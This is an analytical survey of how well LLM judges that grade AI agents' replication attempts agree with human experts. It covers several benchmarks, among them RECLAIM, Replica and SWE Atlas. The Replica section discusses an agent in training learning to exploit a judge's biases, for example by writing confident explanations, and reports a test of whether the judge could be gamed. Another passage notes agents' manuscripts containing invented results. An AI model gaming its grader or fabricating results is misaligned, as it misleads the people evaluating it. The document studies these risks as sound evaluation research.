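RECLAIM's F1 covers only the "reproduced" verdict, whereas JudgeEval's seems to be an average over met and unmet requirements. If the human graders also passed 73 attempts, and 60 of these were among the auditor's 73, then the auditor made 13 wrong passes, 13 wrong fails and 310 correct fails.

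| | RECLAIM, if people also passed 73 | JudgeEval, SimpleJudge with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | whether a whole attempt succeeded | whether an attempt meets one requirement |
| F1 on passes only | 0.82 | not published |
| F1 averaged over passes and fails | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 83% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | about 0.65 (reconstructed) |

The auditor in this example would score 0.89 on JudgeEval's measure. A judge that passed half of RECLAIM's attempts at random would get an F1 of about 0.27 on passes, because few attempts succeed, whereas JudgeEval's random baseline scores 0.49.

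The tasks differ as well as the models, so this doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 5 is a better judge than o3-mini. RECLAIM's auditor has one target per attempt, with a number to compare against, whereas SimpleJudge has to grade hundreds of requirements, many of them about code that nobody has checked by running it. The auditor can also open any file and recompute a result. But its verdict depends on judgements about the data, the settings, where the number came from and the tolerance, and a mistake in any of them can reverse the verdict.

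The errors also affect the published results differently. In PaperBench, wrong marks on single requirements can offset one another within an attempt. In RECLAIM, one wrong verdict changes an agent's reproduction rate by one percentage point, or by about three points within one of the three groups of papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 27 reproductions and Muse Spark 1.2 had 23, so a few wrong verdicts could change their order.

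### A smaller check in materials science

A blind regrade from computational materials science gives more detail about scores but covers far fewer attempts. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUTOMAT, a benchmark of 85 claims from 10 papers. The work involves materials simulations and some machine learning, with specialised software that few ML researchers use, so the results may not carry over to ML replication.

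AUTOMAT's judge is an agent that can explore the attempt's files. It receives an expert-written, step-by-step procedure for reproducing the claim and any available reference code, neither of which RECLAIM's auditor has. The judge scores each attempt from 1 (failed) to 5 (fully reproduced), and a score of at least 4 counts as success.

For the validation, the researchers sampled 40 attempts across the different agents and types of task. Experts in the field scored them on the same five-point scale without seeing the judge's assessment. The researchers also hid the agent's final answer and its evaluation of its own work, so that a confident report couldn't influence the experts. By contrast, RECLAIM's human graders could see the agent's report, which was in the folder.

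The judge and the experts reached a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.69. This version of kappa suits ordered scores because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On a five-point scale, the penalty is the squared difference between the two scores divided by 16, so a difference of one point costs 1/16, two points cost 4/16 and four points cost the full 1. Kappa is then calculated as

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) ÷ (average penalty expected by chance)

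A value of 0.69 means that the average penalty was 31% of what chance would produce given how often each score occurs.

The two scores were within one point of each other for 32 of the 40 attempts (80%), but two graders who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would be that close 52% of the time. For the other eight attempts, the scores differed by at least two points. Because the line between success and failure falls between 3 and 4, a difference that large reverses the verdict unless the scores are 1 and 3. With only 40 attempts, the true share within one point could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%.

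Huang and colleagues describe the judge as slightly stricter than the experts. If that holds for the whole benchmark, the best agent's published success rate of 53% is probably a little too low. They consider the agreement good enough for large-scale analysis but advise against relying on the judge's labels for why individual attempts failed.

### How far experts agree with one another

Like JudgeEval, both validations treat the human grades as correct, so the experts' errors limit the score even a perfect judge could achieve.

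We can illustrate the size of this effect with RECLAIM's figures. Suppose that 73 of its 396 attempts really are reproductions and that the auditor grades every attempt correctly. If the human graders make random errors on 5% of attempts, they wrongly fail 4 of the 73 and wrongly pass 16 of the other 323, and the auditor's F1 would be 0.87. If they err on only 1% of attempts, it would be 0.97. The auditor's measured F1 of 0.82 could therefore be close to the best possible result or well short of it. We can't tell which, because no two people graded the same attempt.

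Studies with at least two human graders come from other fields. The most detailed is *Neurodata Without Boredom*, which tested agents on neuroscience datasets. Two human evaluators independently rated the same 1,236 agent decisions, such as which trials to include or how to align two recordings in time, on a five-level scale. Their ratings correlated at 0.61. When the researchers reduced the scale to "acceptable" and "faulty", the evaluators agreed on 90% of decisions.

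The evaluators disagreed about faults more than that 90% suggests, because most decisions were acceptable. The first evaluator found 159 faulty decisions and the second found 154, but only 95 were on both lists. The next table treats the first evaluator's ratings as correct and measures the second evaluator and four automated judges against them. The judges were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each tested with and without a human-written reference solution. The rates and kappas were calculated from the published counts.

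| Grader | Decisions rated faulty | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human evaluator | 154 | 95% | 40% | 90% | 0.55 |
| Claude, with reference solution | 333 | 80% | 28% | 79% | 0.35 |
| Codex, with reference solution | 469 | 69% | 14% | 71% | 0.30 |
| Claude, without reference solution | 132 | 92% | 72% | 84% | 0.22 |
| Codex, without reference solution | 323 | 78% | 44% | 75% | 0.24 |

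The second evaluator passed 40% of the decisions that the first rated faulty. A judge that did the same would probably seem far too lenient if we had no second person for comparison. Compared with the second evaluator, the judges with a reference solution did well at catching faults, but they were too harsh, rating two to three times as many decisions faulty as either person did. The researchers found that these judges often rejected a solution merely because it differed superficially from the reference.

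The judges' ratings also correlated more strongly with each other (0.73) than with the people's ratings (about 0.50), and more strongly than the two people's ratings did with each other. The judges therefore seem to share a standard that differs from the human one, so when two judges are used to check each other, their agreement may reflect shared errors. When the researchers counted a decision as faulty only if both judges rated it so, there were fewer false alarms, but the combined judge still rated 298 decisions faulty, almost twice as many as either person did.

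The correlation between the two people's ratings, 0.607, also gives a rough limit on how well a judge could do. If each person's rating equals the true quality plus independent random error of the same size, a perfect judge would correlate with either person at the square root of 0.607, or 0.78. The judges' correlation of 0.50 is well below that, so human inconsistency explains only part of their disagreement with the human ratings.

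A benchmark can reduce human error by having several people grade each item. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that coding agents build for users' requests, not replications. Two annotators score each piece of software from 0 to 2 on 11 aspects of quality and give their reasons. A third then examines the software and both sets of scores and sets the final reference score. The researchers rewrote the score descriptions until their human graders agreed well, and only then began to adjust the judge's instructions.

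Their judge, which uses the model GLM-5.3-Flash in the main comparison, matched the human reference 93.0% of the time on whether an aspect scored zero or more than zero, compared with 92.9% for people. Shi and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly substitute for human graders. But they revised its instructions over several rounds to bring its scores closer to the human reference, so agreement may be lower on new software or with different graders. The distinction between zero and more than zero is also the coarsest one on the scale. Most software in their comparison earned over 75% of the available points, so zeros were fairly rare, and a judge that never gave one would have agreed with people most of the time. The researchers also say that agreement between the judge and people still needs to improve.

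In some fields, experts disagree even more. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams from 0 to 18. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.5 points apart. In BenGER's own validation, three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions on a 100-point scale, and the highest and lowest grades differed by 24 points on average.

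Averaging the three grades removes much of this noise. Nagl and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.84 for the average. This statistic is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between solutions, as opposed to differences between graders. A standard formula converts the reliability of an average of three graders, R, into that of a single grader:

reliability of one grader = R ÷ (3 − 2R) = 0.84 ÷ 1.32 = 0.64

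By this estimate, a single reviewer's grade is much less reliable than the average of three. RECLAIM's human labels come from one grader per attempt, though replication attempts are presumably easier to grade consistently than legal essays because they have logs and numbers to check.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a reviewer

If experts disagree this much, agreement with a single expert is a poor test of a judge. A better test is whether replacing one of the experts with the judge would make the grades worse. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative-annotator test for this purpose in 2025, and Nagl and colleagues applied a version of it to their legal judges. Nagl and colleagues' version needs several reviewers who grade some of the same work.

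1. *Leave one reviewer out.* For each solution that this reviewer graded, the test takes the grades of the other people who graded it as the reference.
2. *Compare distances.* It measures how far the reviewer's grade is from the others' grades, and how far the judge's grade is from them. Whichever is closer wins that solution.
3. *Count the wins.* Over all the reviewer's solutions, this gives a share of wins for the judge and a share for the reviewer. In a tie, both count as winning.
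4. *Allow for cost.* The judge is much cheaper than a person, so it may lose slightly more often than it wins. Nagl and colleagues allow a gap of 0.15, the margin that the test's designers recommend for skilled annotators. For comparisons with a single expert, they use 0.20.
5. *Test for significance.* A statistical test decides whether the data show that the judge stays within this margin. If they do, the judge can replace that reviewer.
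6. *Repeat for every reviewer.* The test does the same for each of the others and applies a correction, because several tests at once increase the risk that one succeeds by luck.
7. *Calculate the winning rate.* This is the share of reviewers whom the judge can replace. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose that reviewers A, B and C give a solution 60, 70 and 74 points, and the judge gives it 58. With A left out, the reference is B's 70 and C's 74. A is 12 points away from these on average and the judge is 14 away, so A wins. With B left out, B is 7 points away from the other two on average and the judge is 9 away, so B wins. With C left out, C is 9 points away from A and B on average and the judge is 7 away, so the judge wins, even though its grade is lower than all three reviewers' grades. A judge can therefore do well on this test by staying near the general opinion, or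 because the reviewers are inconsistent.

Nagl and colleagues applied the test to six judge models, using five reviewers who each graded some of the 45 solutions. On solutions written by people, some with AI assistance, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 had a winning rate of 0.60, so they could replace three of the five reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.40, one reviewer short of passing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B reached at most 0.20.

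On solutions written by language models, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate fell to 0.00, and the other five judges' rates also fell. This result is more relevant to replication benchmarks, where language models write every attempt being graded. GPT-5.4-mini's grades also correlated less with the reviewers' average on language models' solutions (0.64) than on human ones (0.76). Tests on human solutions may therefore overstate how well a judge grades models' work.

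However, the drop could be due largely to the small sample. There were only 15 solutions by language models and each got three reviews, so the five reviewers graded an average of nine each. The fewer solutions a reviewer graded, the larger the share of them the judge has to win for the result to be statistically significant. The following figures are rough estimates that assume no ties, a simple t-test and no correction for multiple tests.

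| Solutions graded by the reviewer | Share that the judge must win |
|---|---|
| 9 | about 72% |
| 18 | about 63% |
| 100 | about 51% |
| no limit | just over 42.5% |

The test is supposed to tolerate a judge that is slightly worse than the reviewer, but with nine solutions the judge has to be much better to pass. A winning rate of 0.00 therefore doesn't show that the judge is worse than the reviewers. The passes are uncertain too. Nagl and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.95 for GPT-5.4-mini's 0.60, and they call the result promising but not established. They report that the test's designers recommend 50 to 100 items per reviewer.

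RECLAIM could have met that recommendation with about 30% more grading. Its graders scored each attempt only once, so their scores can't be used for the alternative-annotator test or to estimate how consistent the graders were. If all three had graded the same 60 attempts, they would have added 120 gradings to the 396 they completed. This would have provided enough overlap for a meaningful test on attempts that agents had produced.

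## Comparing the judge's rankings with experts' rankings

People who regrade attempts, as Salunkhe and colleagues did for RECLAIM, have to apply the same absolute scale as the judge. Ranking is less demanding. An expert ranks several attempts at the same paper from best to worst, and the researchers check whether the judge's scores give the same order. Two experts who would give an attempt quite different marks may still agree that it is better than another. Two studies of ML replication have used rankings to test a judge, and a third correlated the judge's scores with human scores. Their results range from strong agreement to agreement only slightly better than chance.

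### Correct order, wrong level

A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of attempts and counts how often the two graders agree about which is better:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. At a tau of 0.5, the graders agree on 75% of pairs. If both graders give scores, researchers often use Pearson's correlation instead, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other.

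Neither measure detects a judge that is too generous to everyone. Suppose an expert and a judge each score four attempts out of 100.

| Attempt | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 85 |
| B | 50 | 70 |
| C | 35 | 55 |
| D | 20 | 40 |
| **Average** | 42.5 | 62.5 |

The judge scores every attempt 20 points higher than the expert does, but tau and Pearson's correlation are both 1. Tau is 1 because the two graders rank all six pairs of attempts in the same order. Pearson's correlation is 1 because its formula subtracts each grader's own average, which removes the 20-point difference. Attempt A, for example, is 22.5 points above each grader's average. If a benchmark counted 60 points as a successful replication, the expert would pass one attempt and the judge two.

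This error does no harm when one judge grades all the agents in a comparison, but it matters when readers take the score as a measure of how much of a paper an agent can replicate.

### Authors rank code for their own papers

In *Paper2Code*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) present PaperCoder, a system that plans and writes a code repository from a paper. To test their judge, they asked each paper's first author to rank several repositories that different systems had written for it. They compared PaperCoder with two simpler versions, one that saw only the paper's abstract and one that wrote the code from the full paper in a single step. In a separate comparison, they used ChatDev and MetaGPT, two general systems in which several language-model agents develop software together.

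The judge was o3-mini with high reasoning effort. It listed the components that the paper requires, sorted them by importance, criticised how the repository implemented each one, and gave an overall score from 1 to 5. Seo and colleagues averaged several scores per repository. They tested the judge in two modes, giving it either the paper alone or the paper and its released code.

The judge's rankings correlated with the authors' at 0.78 when the judge was given the released code and 0.73 when it was not. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.71. The average scores differed considerably between the two modes.

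| System | Judge's score with released code | Judge's score without it | Difference | Authors' average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCoder | 3.66 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 1.22 and 1.13 |
| Full paper, single step | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.91 | 2.09 |
| ChatDev | 2.68 | 3.82 | 1.14 | 2.43 |
| MetaGPT | 2.61 | 3.39 | 0.78 | 2.43 |
| Abstract only | 2.26 | 2.94 | 0.68 | 2.70 |

The judge ranks the five systems in the same order with or without the released code, but without it the scores are 0.7 to 1.1 points higher on a scale that spans only four points. Over the 90 papers in the main benchmark, scores with and without the code had a correlation of 0.79. Seo and colleagues conclude that grading without the released code is a reliable substitute for grading with it. That is reasonable for deciding which system is better but, as the table shows, not for the scores themselves.

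Seo and colleagues also use the more generous mode, in which the judge sees no reference code, to conclude that PaperCoder performs on par with the original authors' code. In that mode, the judge gave PaperCoder's repositories averages of 4.73 to 4.77, depending on the conference, and the original authors' repositories 4.80 to 4.84. But when the judge could see the original authors' code, it gave PaperCoder only 3.68 to 3.83. The near-tie may therefore exist mainly because both sets of scores are close to the maximum of 5. The human rankings can't show whether PaperCoder matches the original authors' code, because participants ranked only generated repositories against one another.

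The ranking task was also fairly easy. Of the 25 participants, 22 ranked PaperCoder first, and the human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.79. Based on the authors' average ranks, we estimate that a judge that always put PaperCoder first and ordered the other two systems at random would still have a correlation of about 0.6 with the authors. The real judges did better, but much of their agreement with the authors probably comes from recognising one clearly superior system.

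Another risk is that the judge may have favoured code in its own style, since o3-mini was both the default judge and the default model inside PaperCoder. Seo and colleagues also built PaperCoder on three open models, and the human experts and the judge ranked all four versions in the same order, with o3-mini first. This is some reassurance, but the open models were so much weaker that a modest bias towards o3-mini would not have changed the order.

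Automated graders can also miss faults that experts notice, at least when they grade manuscripts instead of code. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) had six AI research systems write 45 manuscripts from specifications based on outstanding papers at a 2025 conference. They then compared automated conference-style reviews with reviews by human experts. The experts consistently found flawed methods, invented results and reproducibility failures in the work of all six systems, but the automated reviews did not. The experts also rated the cheapest system above the most resource-intensive one, which used 38 times as many input tokens.

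### Five students and three kinds of judge score

*AUTOREPRODUCE* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used scores instead of rankings. Its benchmark has 13 papers from different areas of machine learning, each with reference code that the researchers cleaned up and ran. OpenAI's o1 model graded every attempt in three ways.

- For the *paper-level* score, o1 first extracted five key points from the paper, then gave the attempt up to 20 points for each.
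- For the *code-level* score, it compared the attempt with the reference code on overall structure, model details, training details and the completeness of the experiment.
- For the *mixed* score, it used both the key points and the reference code.

Three PhD students, a master's student and an undergraduate, all in electrical engineering, computer science or related subjects, graded the attempts. They gave up to 10 points for the method, 5 for the parameters and 5 for the experimental pipeline, which covers data handling, training and evaluation. The next table gives their totals as percentages. The last row gives the range of Pearson correlations between the judge and the students for the four systems.

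| Attempts by | Students | Paper-level | Code-level | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev with GPT-4o | 44 | 57 | 33 | 43 |
| PaperCoder with o3-mini | 66 | 90 | 48 | 60 |
| AutoReproduce with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71 | 90 | 54 | 70 |
| AutoReproduce with o3-mini | 73 | 91 | 58 | 75 |
| **Correlation with students** | | 0.37–0.52 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.78–0.83 |

The code-level judge resembles the worked example, except that its scores are too low instead of too high. Its correlations are nearly as high as the mixed judge's and it puts the four systems in the students' order, but its averages are 12 to 19 points below theirs. The paper-level judge's averages are 13 to 24 points above the students', and it hardly distinguishes the top three systems. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high scores to papers describing their methods in general terms, so code that does something broadly similar can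 get nearly full marks. They attribute the low scores to reference code containing many settings that the paper never mentions, so a judge that compares code with code penalises an agent for details it could not have known.

The mixed scores are within 6 points of the students' averages, so they match the students best of the three in level as well as order. But the students saw the same materials as the mixed judge, and Zhao and colleagues based the students' instructions on its prompt, so the students' standard was closer to the mixed judge's from the start. The students also spent only 15 to 25 minutes on each attempt, with the help of summaries written by a language model.

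Zhao and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for each system, across papers, so they don't directly measure how well the judge ranks different attempts at the same paper. A correlation of 0.83 for PaperCoder means that the judge tended to give it higher scores on the papers where the students did too. Some of that correlation could come from the judge recognizing which papers are easy to implement, even if it couldn't tell a better attempt at one paper from a worse one. The sample is also small. If each correlation is based on 13 papers, a value of 0.81 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.94.

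### How Replica's judge grades a figure

The most detailed ranking study is also the least favourable to the judge. In August 2026, Falck and colleagues published Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers, which they built to train an agent called Faraday. The 242 training tasks come from ML papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to science.

In each task, an agent tries to rebuild one figure from a paper by running real experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a results plot in the paper, and software removes it. The agent receives the rest of the paper and the caption, and has an hour and a seventh of a high-end graphics processor. If the original experiment is too large, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version that fits. It submits a plot, its code and a written explanation.

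A rubric for the task then guides the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 writes it from a short general prompt, without seeing the original plot, so that it focuses on the paper's claim instead of axis ranges or exact values. The judge scores five aspects:

1. how closely the new figure resembles the original;
2. how well the results support the paper's claim;
3. whether the code implements and tests what the paper describes;
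4. whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power;
5. whether it followed the rules and didn't cheat.

The rubric describes what would earn 0, 0.5 or 1 on an aspect. One example is for a 2002 paper on recurrent neural networks that learn precise timing, which tests whether certain extra connections reduce the training a network needs. An attempt gets 0.5 for implementation if it uses the same standard library network for both versions and changes only a setting. It gets 0.5 for resemblance if it plots only one of the two networks. Claude couldn't see the figure, so it inferred from the paper's text that there should be two curves. If an inference like this is wrong, an attempt could lose points for omitting something that the original also omitted, though the judge sees the original plot and might notice.

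The judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, has ten minutes in the agent's workspace, where it can read the code, the code's revision history and a full record of what the agent did. It scores each aspect between 0 and 1, and the attempt's score is the average.

### Experts and judge put Replica's attempts in order

Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had a PhD or were working on one. They preferred people with a paper at a major ML conference, and paid each participant £150 per task, plus bonuses. Participants saw the paper, the original plot, and each attempt's code and transcript, but not which model had made the attempt. Before ranking, they had to explain what the original plot shows and suggest a way to reproduce it. They also had to justify where they placed each attempt. The researchers told them to focus on the science and ignore formatting differences.

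The 117 rankings come from two studies. In the first, 19 people produced 76 rankings of six attempts each. Falck and colleagues compared these rankings with those of two judges, the rubric judge and one that used the same model with a single prompt for every task. That prompt was modelled on the instructions to the human participants.

They started with 131 tasks that an expert with a general ML background could assess and kept those on which both judges gave widely spread scores. From these, they picked the ten on which the judges disagreed most, with at most one task per paper. They reasoned that tasks on which the judges agree can't show which judge is closer to human opinion. The table converts each tau into the share of pairs ranked in the same order, assuming no ties.

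| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself, on a second run | 0.66 | 83% |
| Constant-prompt judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with people | 0.19 | 60% |
| Constant-prompt judge with people | 0.15 | 58% |
| Two random orders | 0 | 50% |

Six attempts make 15 pairs, so the rubric judge agreed with people on about nine of them, while a random order would agree on seven or eight. Falck and colleagues also looked at only the pairs that the two judges ordered differently, with a score gap of more than 0.02 from each judge. People agreed with the rubric judge on 63% of these pairs, which is not significantly different from 50% (p = 0.109).

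These figures give little support to the paper's claim that its rubric judge "reliably captures human taste". The rubric does make the judge more consistent. Falck and colleagues found that the constant-prompt judge needed eight gradings per attempt to get its noise as low as the rubric judge's after three. But a judge can be consistent by repeating the same mistakes, and the gain in agreement with people, from 0.15 to 0.19, is small by comparison.

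The rubric judge would probably score above 0.19 on randomly chosen tasks, though Falck and colleagues did not test this. Their study sought out tasks where the two judges ordered pairs differently. On each such pair, one judge must disagree with any given person, so choosing these tasks lowers the judges' average agreement with people.

Disagreement among the participants also partly explains the rubric judge's low agreement with them, since they agreed with one another at only 0.30. But if we assume normally distributed scores and make the same assumption about human errors as for the neuroscience ratings, a perfect judge would reach a tau of roughly 0.47 with a single person. By that estimate, the rubric judge is well short of what is possible on these ten tasks.

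Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the judge disagrees with people on several of the ten tasks and see room for improvement. The tasks range from a 1998 comparison of how much memory different handwriting classifiers need to a 2026 experiment on training a small language model in interactive environments. Many require judging whether a much smaller experiment still tests the original claim, and experts may well disagree about that.

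### When the judge's score is also the training reward

Replica's judge both evaluates Faraday and provides the reward for its training. Faraday is based on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model that directs Codex to write the code. During training, Faraday makes eight attempts at each task, and the training algorithm reinforces the behaviour in attempts that score higher than the others.

An error that shifts every score equally doesn't affect this process. If one attempt scores 0.60 and the other seven average 0.50, its advantage is 0.10. A judge that adds 0.20 to every score gives 0.80 and 0.70, and the advantage is still 0.10. Training depends on the order of the attempts and the gaps between them, so a ranking study is the right kind of check for a reward, but not enough for a published score.

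Errors that favour some attempts over others are more dangerous when the judge's scores are used to train an agent than in an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a judge slightly overrates attempts with a confident, well-organised explanation. This adds a little noise to a benchmark, but an agent in training learns to write such explanations whether or not its experiments improve, so the error affects more and more of its attempts. The judge's agreement with experts could then fall during training even though the judge hasn't changed. A human check that used only other agents' attempts would miss this.

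The first human study did include the agent in training. Four of the six attempts in each task came from the training run, one from each of four periods between steps 143 and 635 of 659. The other two were by Claude Opus 4.8 and by GPT-5.5 in Codex. Falck and colleagues could have checked whether people agreed with the judge less often about late attempts than about early ones, but they published only the combined results. The study therefore doesn't show whether Faraday had begun to exploit the judge's errors.

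The second study examined the finished agent. Eleven people produced 41 rankings of three attempts each, by Faraday, Claude and Codex, on 29 tasks. As in the first study, the researchers selected cases deliberately, using only those in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. People usually agreed with the judge, ranking Faraday above Claude in 80% of cases, above Codex in 88%, and above both in 71%. A random order would put Faraday above both 33% of the time.

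The paper's headline results depend on the smaller differences. According to the judge, Faraday outperforms both Claude and Codex on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks, but its average on the test tasks is only 6% above Claude's and 8% above Codex's. Falck and colleagues say that their study can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average, and that this would require a larger study on randomly selected tasks. It would also help to include cases where the judge put Claude or Codex well ahead. If people often preferred Faraday in those cases, the judge would be undervaluing Faraday. If they nearly always agreed with the judge, its scores would be more credible both when they favor Faraday and when they favor a rival.

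There is some evidence that the judge isn't easy to exploit. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the instructions for Codex 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts, and Codex scored hardly better with the final version than with the original. They also never showed Faraday the rubrics during training. But rewriting instructions is a much weaker form of optimisation than training a model for hundreds of steps, so Faraday may have found weaknesses that the rewriting missed.

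The judge also ranked Faraday above Codex on 19 of 20 altered tasks, in which the researchers had changed the dataset or the claim to be tested, and above Claude on five of eight tasks that allowed up to eight hours and eight processors. Falck and colleagues point out that they did not check the judge against people on either kind of task.

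## Grading the same attempts again, or with another judge

Expert labels, blind regrades and rankings all take people many hours. Two quicker checks need no experts. Researchers can have one judge grade the same attempts several times, or have another model grade them. Repeated grading measures how much of a score is noise, and changing the judge shows how much the score depends on the choice of judge. Neither check establishes whether the grades are right, since a judge that marked every requirement as failed would agree with itself perfectly.

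### A lower limit on the error rate

If a judge passes a leaf requirement on one run and fails it on the next, one of the two marks must be wrong, provided the requirement has a single right answer. So if two runs differ on a share d of the leaves, their average error rate is at least d ÷ 2. The same holds for two different judges.

The real error rate can be much higher, because both runs can make the same mistake. Where expert labels exist for the same leaves, we can calculate how often that happens. If e₁ and e₂ are the two runs' error rates against the expert, then

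share of leaves that both runs get wrong = (e₁ + e₂ − d) ÷ 2

In *SkillForgeBench*, the GPT-5.5 judge's error rates on two runs (e₁ and e₂) were 3.6% and 3.4%, and the runs disagreed on 3.3% of decisions (d). The disagreement rate alone implies an average error rate of at least 1.65%, about half of the measured average. If every decision was a plain pass or fail, both runs were wrong on the same 1.85% of decisions. Roughly half of each run's errors therefore also occurred in the other run, and voting over several gradings can't remove errors that recur every time.

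### Four gradings of 52 research papers

The most detailed repeat-grading study of current judges is *Into the Unknown* (2026), which covers a related task. Lee, Kim and colleagues collected 15 open research problems from scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. An agent receives a scientific paper, its code and data, and a direction for follow-up work, then has to run the experiments and write a new paper. This isn't replication, because there is no published result to match, but the grading is similar. The rubrics use PaperBench's file format and break down into small questions, and the judge is an agent that examines the paper, code and logs.

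A submission has to be honest (no fabricated or untraceable claims), complete (every required file and record is included) and sufficient (it meets the scientist's conditions for success). Under strict grading, a single failed question fails the whole condition.

Lee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times. The table gives the share of cases in which a judge's four gradings were identical.

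| What the four gradings had to agree on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Whether the submission is honest | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Whether it is honest and complete | 100% | 78.8% |
| Whether it is honest, complete and sufficient | 100% | 98.1% |
| One question in the scientist's rubric | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| One question in the integrity rubric | 87.6% | 92.7% |

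Claude's answers to single questions change less often, but its verdicts on whole submissions change more often. Both can be true because a submission passes only if it passes every question. A submission that fails the same question in all four gradings gets the same verdict each time, however much the other answers vary. But if it passes all the other questions and the judge's answer to the remaining one varies, the verdict changes whenever that answer does. A judge that consistently fails nearly every submission on at least one question will therefore look very consistent on whole submissions.

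GPT-6 Astra's gradings agreed perfectly because none of them passed any of the 52 submissions as both honest and complete. Claude's gradings disagreed on this point for 11 of the 52, so Claude passed each of those 11 at least once. For one submission, Claude's gradings disagreed about whether it met all three conditions, so at least one grading found it fully valid. The benchmark's main result, that none of 135 submissions is valid, is based on GPT-6 Astra's marks. A majority vote of Claude's gradings might have given the same result, but Claude seems to be the more lenient judge, and would probably have changed the published count of 21 honest submissions out of 135.

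Lee and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra their main judge because its decisions about whole submissions were more repeatable. When few submissions come close to passing, a judge can be repeatable by being harsh as well as by being careful. They acknowledge that a judge can agree with itself while disagreeing with experts, and they checked for this separately. The original papers' authors each read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups and answered questions about them. The researchers split the answers into individual criticisms and looked for each one in the judge's marks.

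| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The match on the first row is perfect, but if the experts' comments were nearly all complaints, as the word "criticisms" suggests, a judge that failed every question would also have matched all those complaints. The check can therefore expose a judge that overlooks faults, but not one that finds faults where there are none. To decide between GPT-6 Astra and the more lenient Claude, we would need a test that can expose the second kind of judge.

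### Mistakes that come back every time

Judges now almost always give the same answers when simpler grading questions are repeated. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and reorganising code, not on ML replication. The judge marks each item of an expert-written rubric as present or absent, and the items are deliberately small and self-contained.

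The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025 version) grade 30 answers to codebase questions five times each. All five gradings agreed on 99.2% of 510 rubric items, and the average kappa between pairs of runs was 0.98.

The same model's grades matched people's less closely than they matched its own on a second run. On a separate set of 200 gradings from all three kinds of task, its kappa with human graders was 0.88, which corresponds to disagreement on roughly 4% to 6% of items, depending on how many passed. Two of its own runs differed on no more than about 0.5%. If the two samples are comparable, the formula above implies that more than nine-tenths of its disagreements with people would recur on a second run. Some of these may be human mistakes, but repeated grading would reveal almost none of them, whoever was wrong.

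The gap was much wider for Falck and colleagues' rubric judge, which had a tau of 0.66 with itself and 0.19 with people. That judge had to assess a whole ML replication attempt, while Raghavendra and colleagues' judge only had to check whether something specific was present. PaperBench's leaf requirements lie somewhere in between, since some involve checking that something is present ("the script recorded this score") and others involve judging whether it is correct ("the code implements this loss correctly").

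Repeated grading is still useful for showing a benchmark's designers how large a difference between two agents could be due to the judge's randomness alone. That variation should be measured in the same unit as the published score, because Lee and colleagues' results show that steady marks on single questions can still produce unsteady verdicts.

### Swapping the judge

Grading with a different judge reveals errors that the first makes consistently, if the new judge doesn't share them. Raghavendra and colleagues had three newer models grade the same responses, with 1,306 marks in all.

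| Pair of judges | Kappa | F1, averaged over both marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 differs from the other two judges more than they differ from each other, but that doesn't make it the worst of the three. In the comparison with human graders, which used the previous generation of models, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the humans best (0.88, against 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro). Because a judge that disagrees with the others can be right, a vote among judges from different companies isn't a safe substitute for human labels. The researchers kept Claude Opus 4.5 as their judge and advise developers to keep the judge's version fixed and compare scores only under the same judge.

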